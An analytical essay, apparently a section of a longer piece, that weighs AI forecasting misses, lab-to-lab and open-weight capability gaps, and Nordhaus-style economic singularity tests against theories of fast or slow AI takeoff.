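AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, did worst. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

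Cotra made a similar mistake with METR's time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she describes predicting a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, though the long-run trend implied 20 hours or less. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached half the horizon she had predicted.

These misses are consistent with gradual progress. People tend to underestimate even smooth exponential growth, and benchmark scores make progress look more sudden than it is. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, models usually solve almost nothing for a long time, then improve rapidly as the questions come within reach. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. A forecaster who expects the rapid rise a year or two too late will miss the score by a wide margin.

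Still, most of the errors were underestimates of AI progress. This weakens any argument that relied on the slower forecasts to conclude that AI would have little effect for decades. But company leaders overestimated progress, which is a reason not to go to the opposite extreme.

### How far followers trail

A local explosion requires one project to get far ahead of all the others, and so far the leading companies have stayed close together. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 based on users' blind comparisons of answers, according to Stanford HAI, followed by xAI's at 1,495, Google's at 1,494 and OpenAI's at 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 53% of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424, so Anthropic's model would win about 61% of comparisons against it. But ordinary users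 may not notice differences in the hardest kinds of work, so the ratings probably understate some of the gaps.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give another measure of how quickly knowledge spreads. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best public closed models by about three months, and the best American one by about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds a longer lag in security work. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 129 days, a three-month lag means the leader can do tasks about 1.6 times as long, and a seven-month lag about three times as long.

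This is good evidence for Hanson's claim that AI developers copy or rediscover one another's advances. If one company's methods had been impossible to match, its rivals should have fallen further behind each year. It is harder to judge how large a lead would matter in a takeoff. If AI research were running ten times as fast, a follower three months behind would be behind by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Yudkowsky imagines progress so fast that a week's lead is decisive, and every measured lag between companies is longer than that.

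Public models may also give a misleading picture. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely, and some are discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use. Raschka's three-month gap is measured against public models, so the gap to the best existing models must be larger, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

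If this separation lasted, it would weaken Hanson's argument that trade spreads improvements, because rivals can't buy a model that its developer never sells. But Axios describes two companies in this position, so its report is better evidence of a growing gap between leaders and followers than of a single leader.

METR's figures show progress speeding up 1.9-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold across all developers, which is weak evidence for a local explosion. Anthropic may be pulling away, but METR offers two other explanations that don't imply a growing lead. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

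### Looking for a singularity in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus proposes tests for whether AI and computing are about to transform the economy. He defines a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, close to the rate needed for Christiano's four-year doubling. As in the Jones–Tonetti model, the outcome depends on how easily the fast-improving input can replace the others.

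In his model, "information capital" improves quickly while labour grows slowly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production, and growth keeps accelerating. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth rises sharply after about seventy years. It passes 20% around the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

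Nordhaus looked for early signs of this in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Date implied by the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, close to 1 | |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | |
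| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | More than a century away |
| Official figures are hiding fast productivity growth | No | |

He also considered whether growth might speed up if shoppers spent more on whatever computers make cheap. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, people generally spent a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices fell fastest. This slowed growth by only about 0.1% a year.

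Later evidence on two of the tests is no more favourable to a singularity. Most of the studies that Jones and Tonetti reviewed found an elasticity clearly below 1, and American productivity growth was still trending downward in 2022. Computers' share of business income has also fallen, although Nordhaus's measure of information capital also includes software and other intellectual property.

The tests are better at ruling out a takeoff that is already under way than at predicting when one will start. Nordhaus gets his dates by extending the trends at a constant pace, but a singularity would speed them up. The elasticity could also change, because it depends on what machines can do. In his example of an aeroplane's crew, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none removes the need for pilots.

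#### Growth in 2026

World growth contradicts some of the curves that forecasters fitted to past data, but not the main theories behind them. The 3.1% forecast for 2026 is about half of what Hanson's preferred model implies, and Roodman's equation implies even faster growth. Vinding and others who expect steady or slowing growth would predict growth this slow. Yudkowsky would also expect it just before an explosion, and Davidson would expect it while machines still can't do most human work.

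Even if AI were already helping, it would take a while for productivity data to show which of these views is right. If the additive trend continues, American total factor productivity will grow by about 0.8% in 2026. Adding 0.7 percentage points, the highest near-term estimate for AI that Jones and Tonetti cite, would bring growth to 1.5%, the same rate the trend gives for the early 1970s. Nobody could tell from a rise of this size whether growth was about to explode or had received an ordinary boost from a useful technology.

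World growth above about 6% would be more informative, because it would exceed even the 1960s boom. If AI caused several years of such growth, that would favour continuous acceleration over both steady growth and a sudden explosion. Christiano's four-year doubling of world output would settle more, but only after years of extraordinary growth.

AI companies' revenue may give an earlier signal. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. All three rates are above threefold a year, the rate at which AI output would start to fail Christiano's test if that growth continued until AI produced as much as people do. They are also faster than the yearly doubling Christiano once suggested for Codex,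 and they bring AI closer to the trillions in revenue that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely before an explosion.

Growth that fast may not last. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. The $100 billion that Todd counted in July is less than a thousandth of world output, which is more than $110 trillion at current prices. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion by mid-2029, and the increase in the final year alone would equal about 1.6% of today's world output. Some of the money would replace other spending, but an effect that large should be visible in the growth figures.
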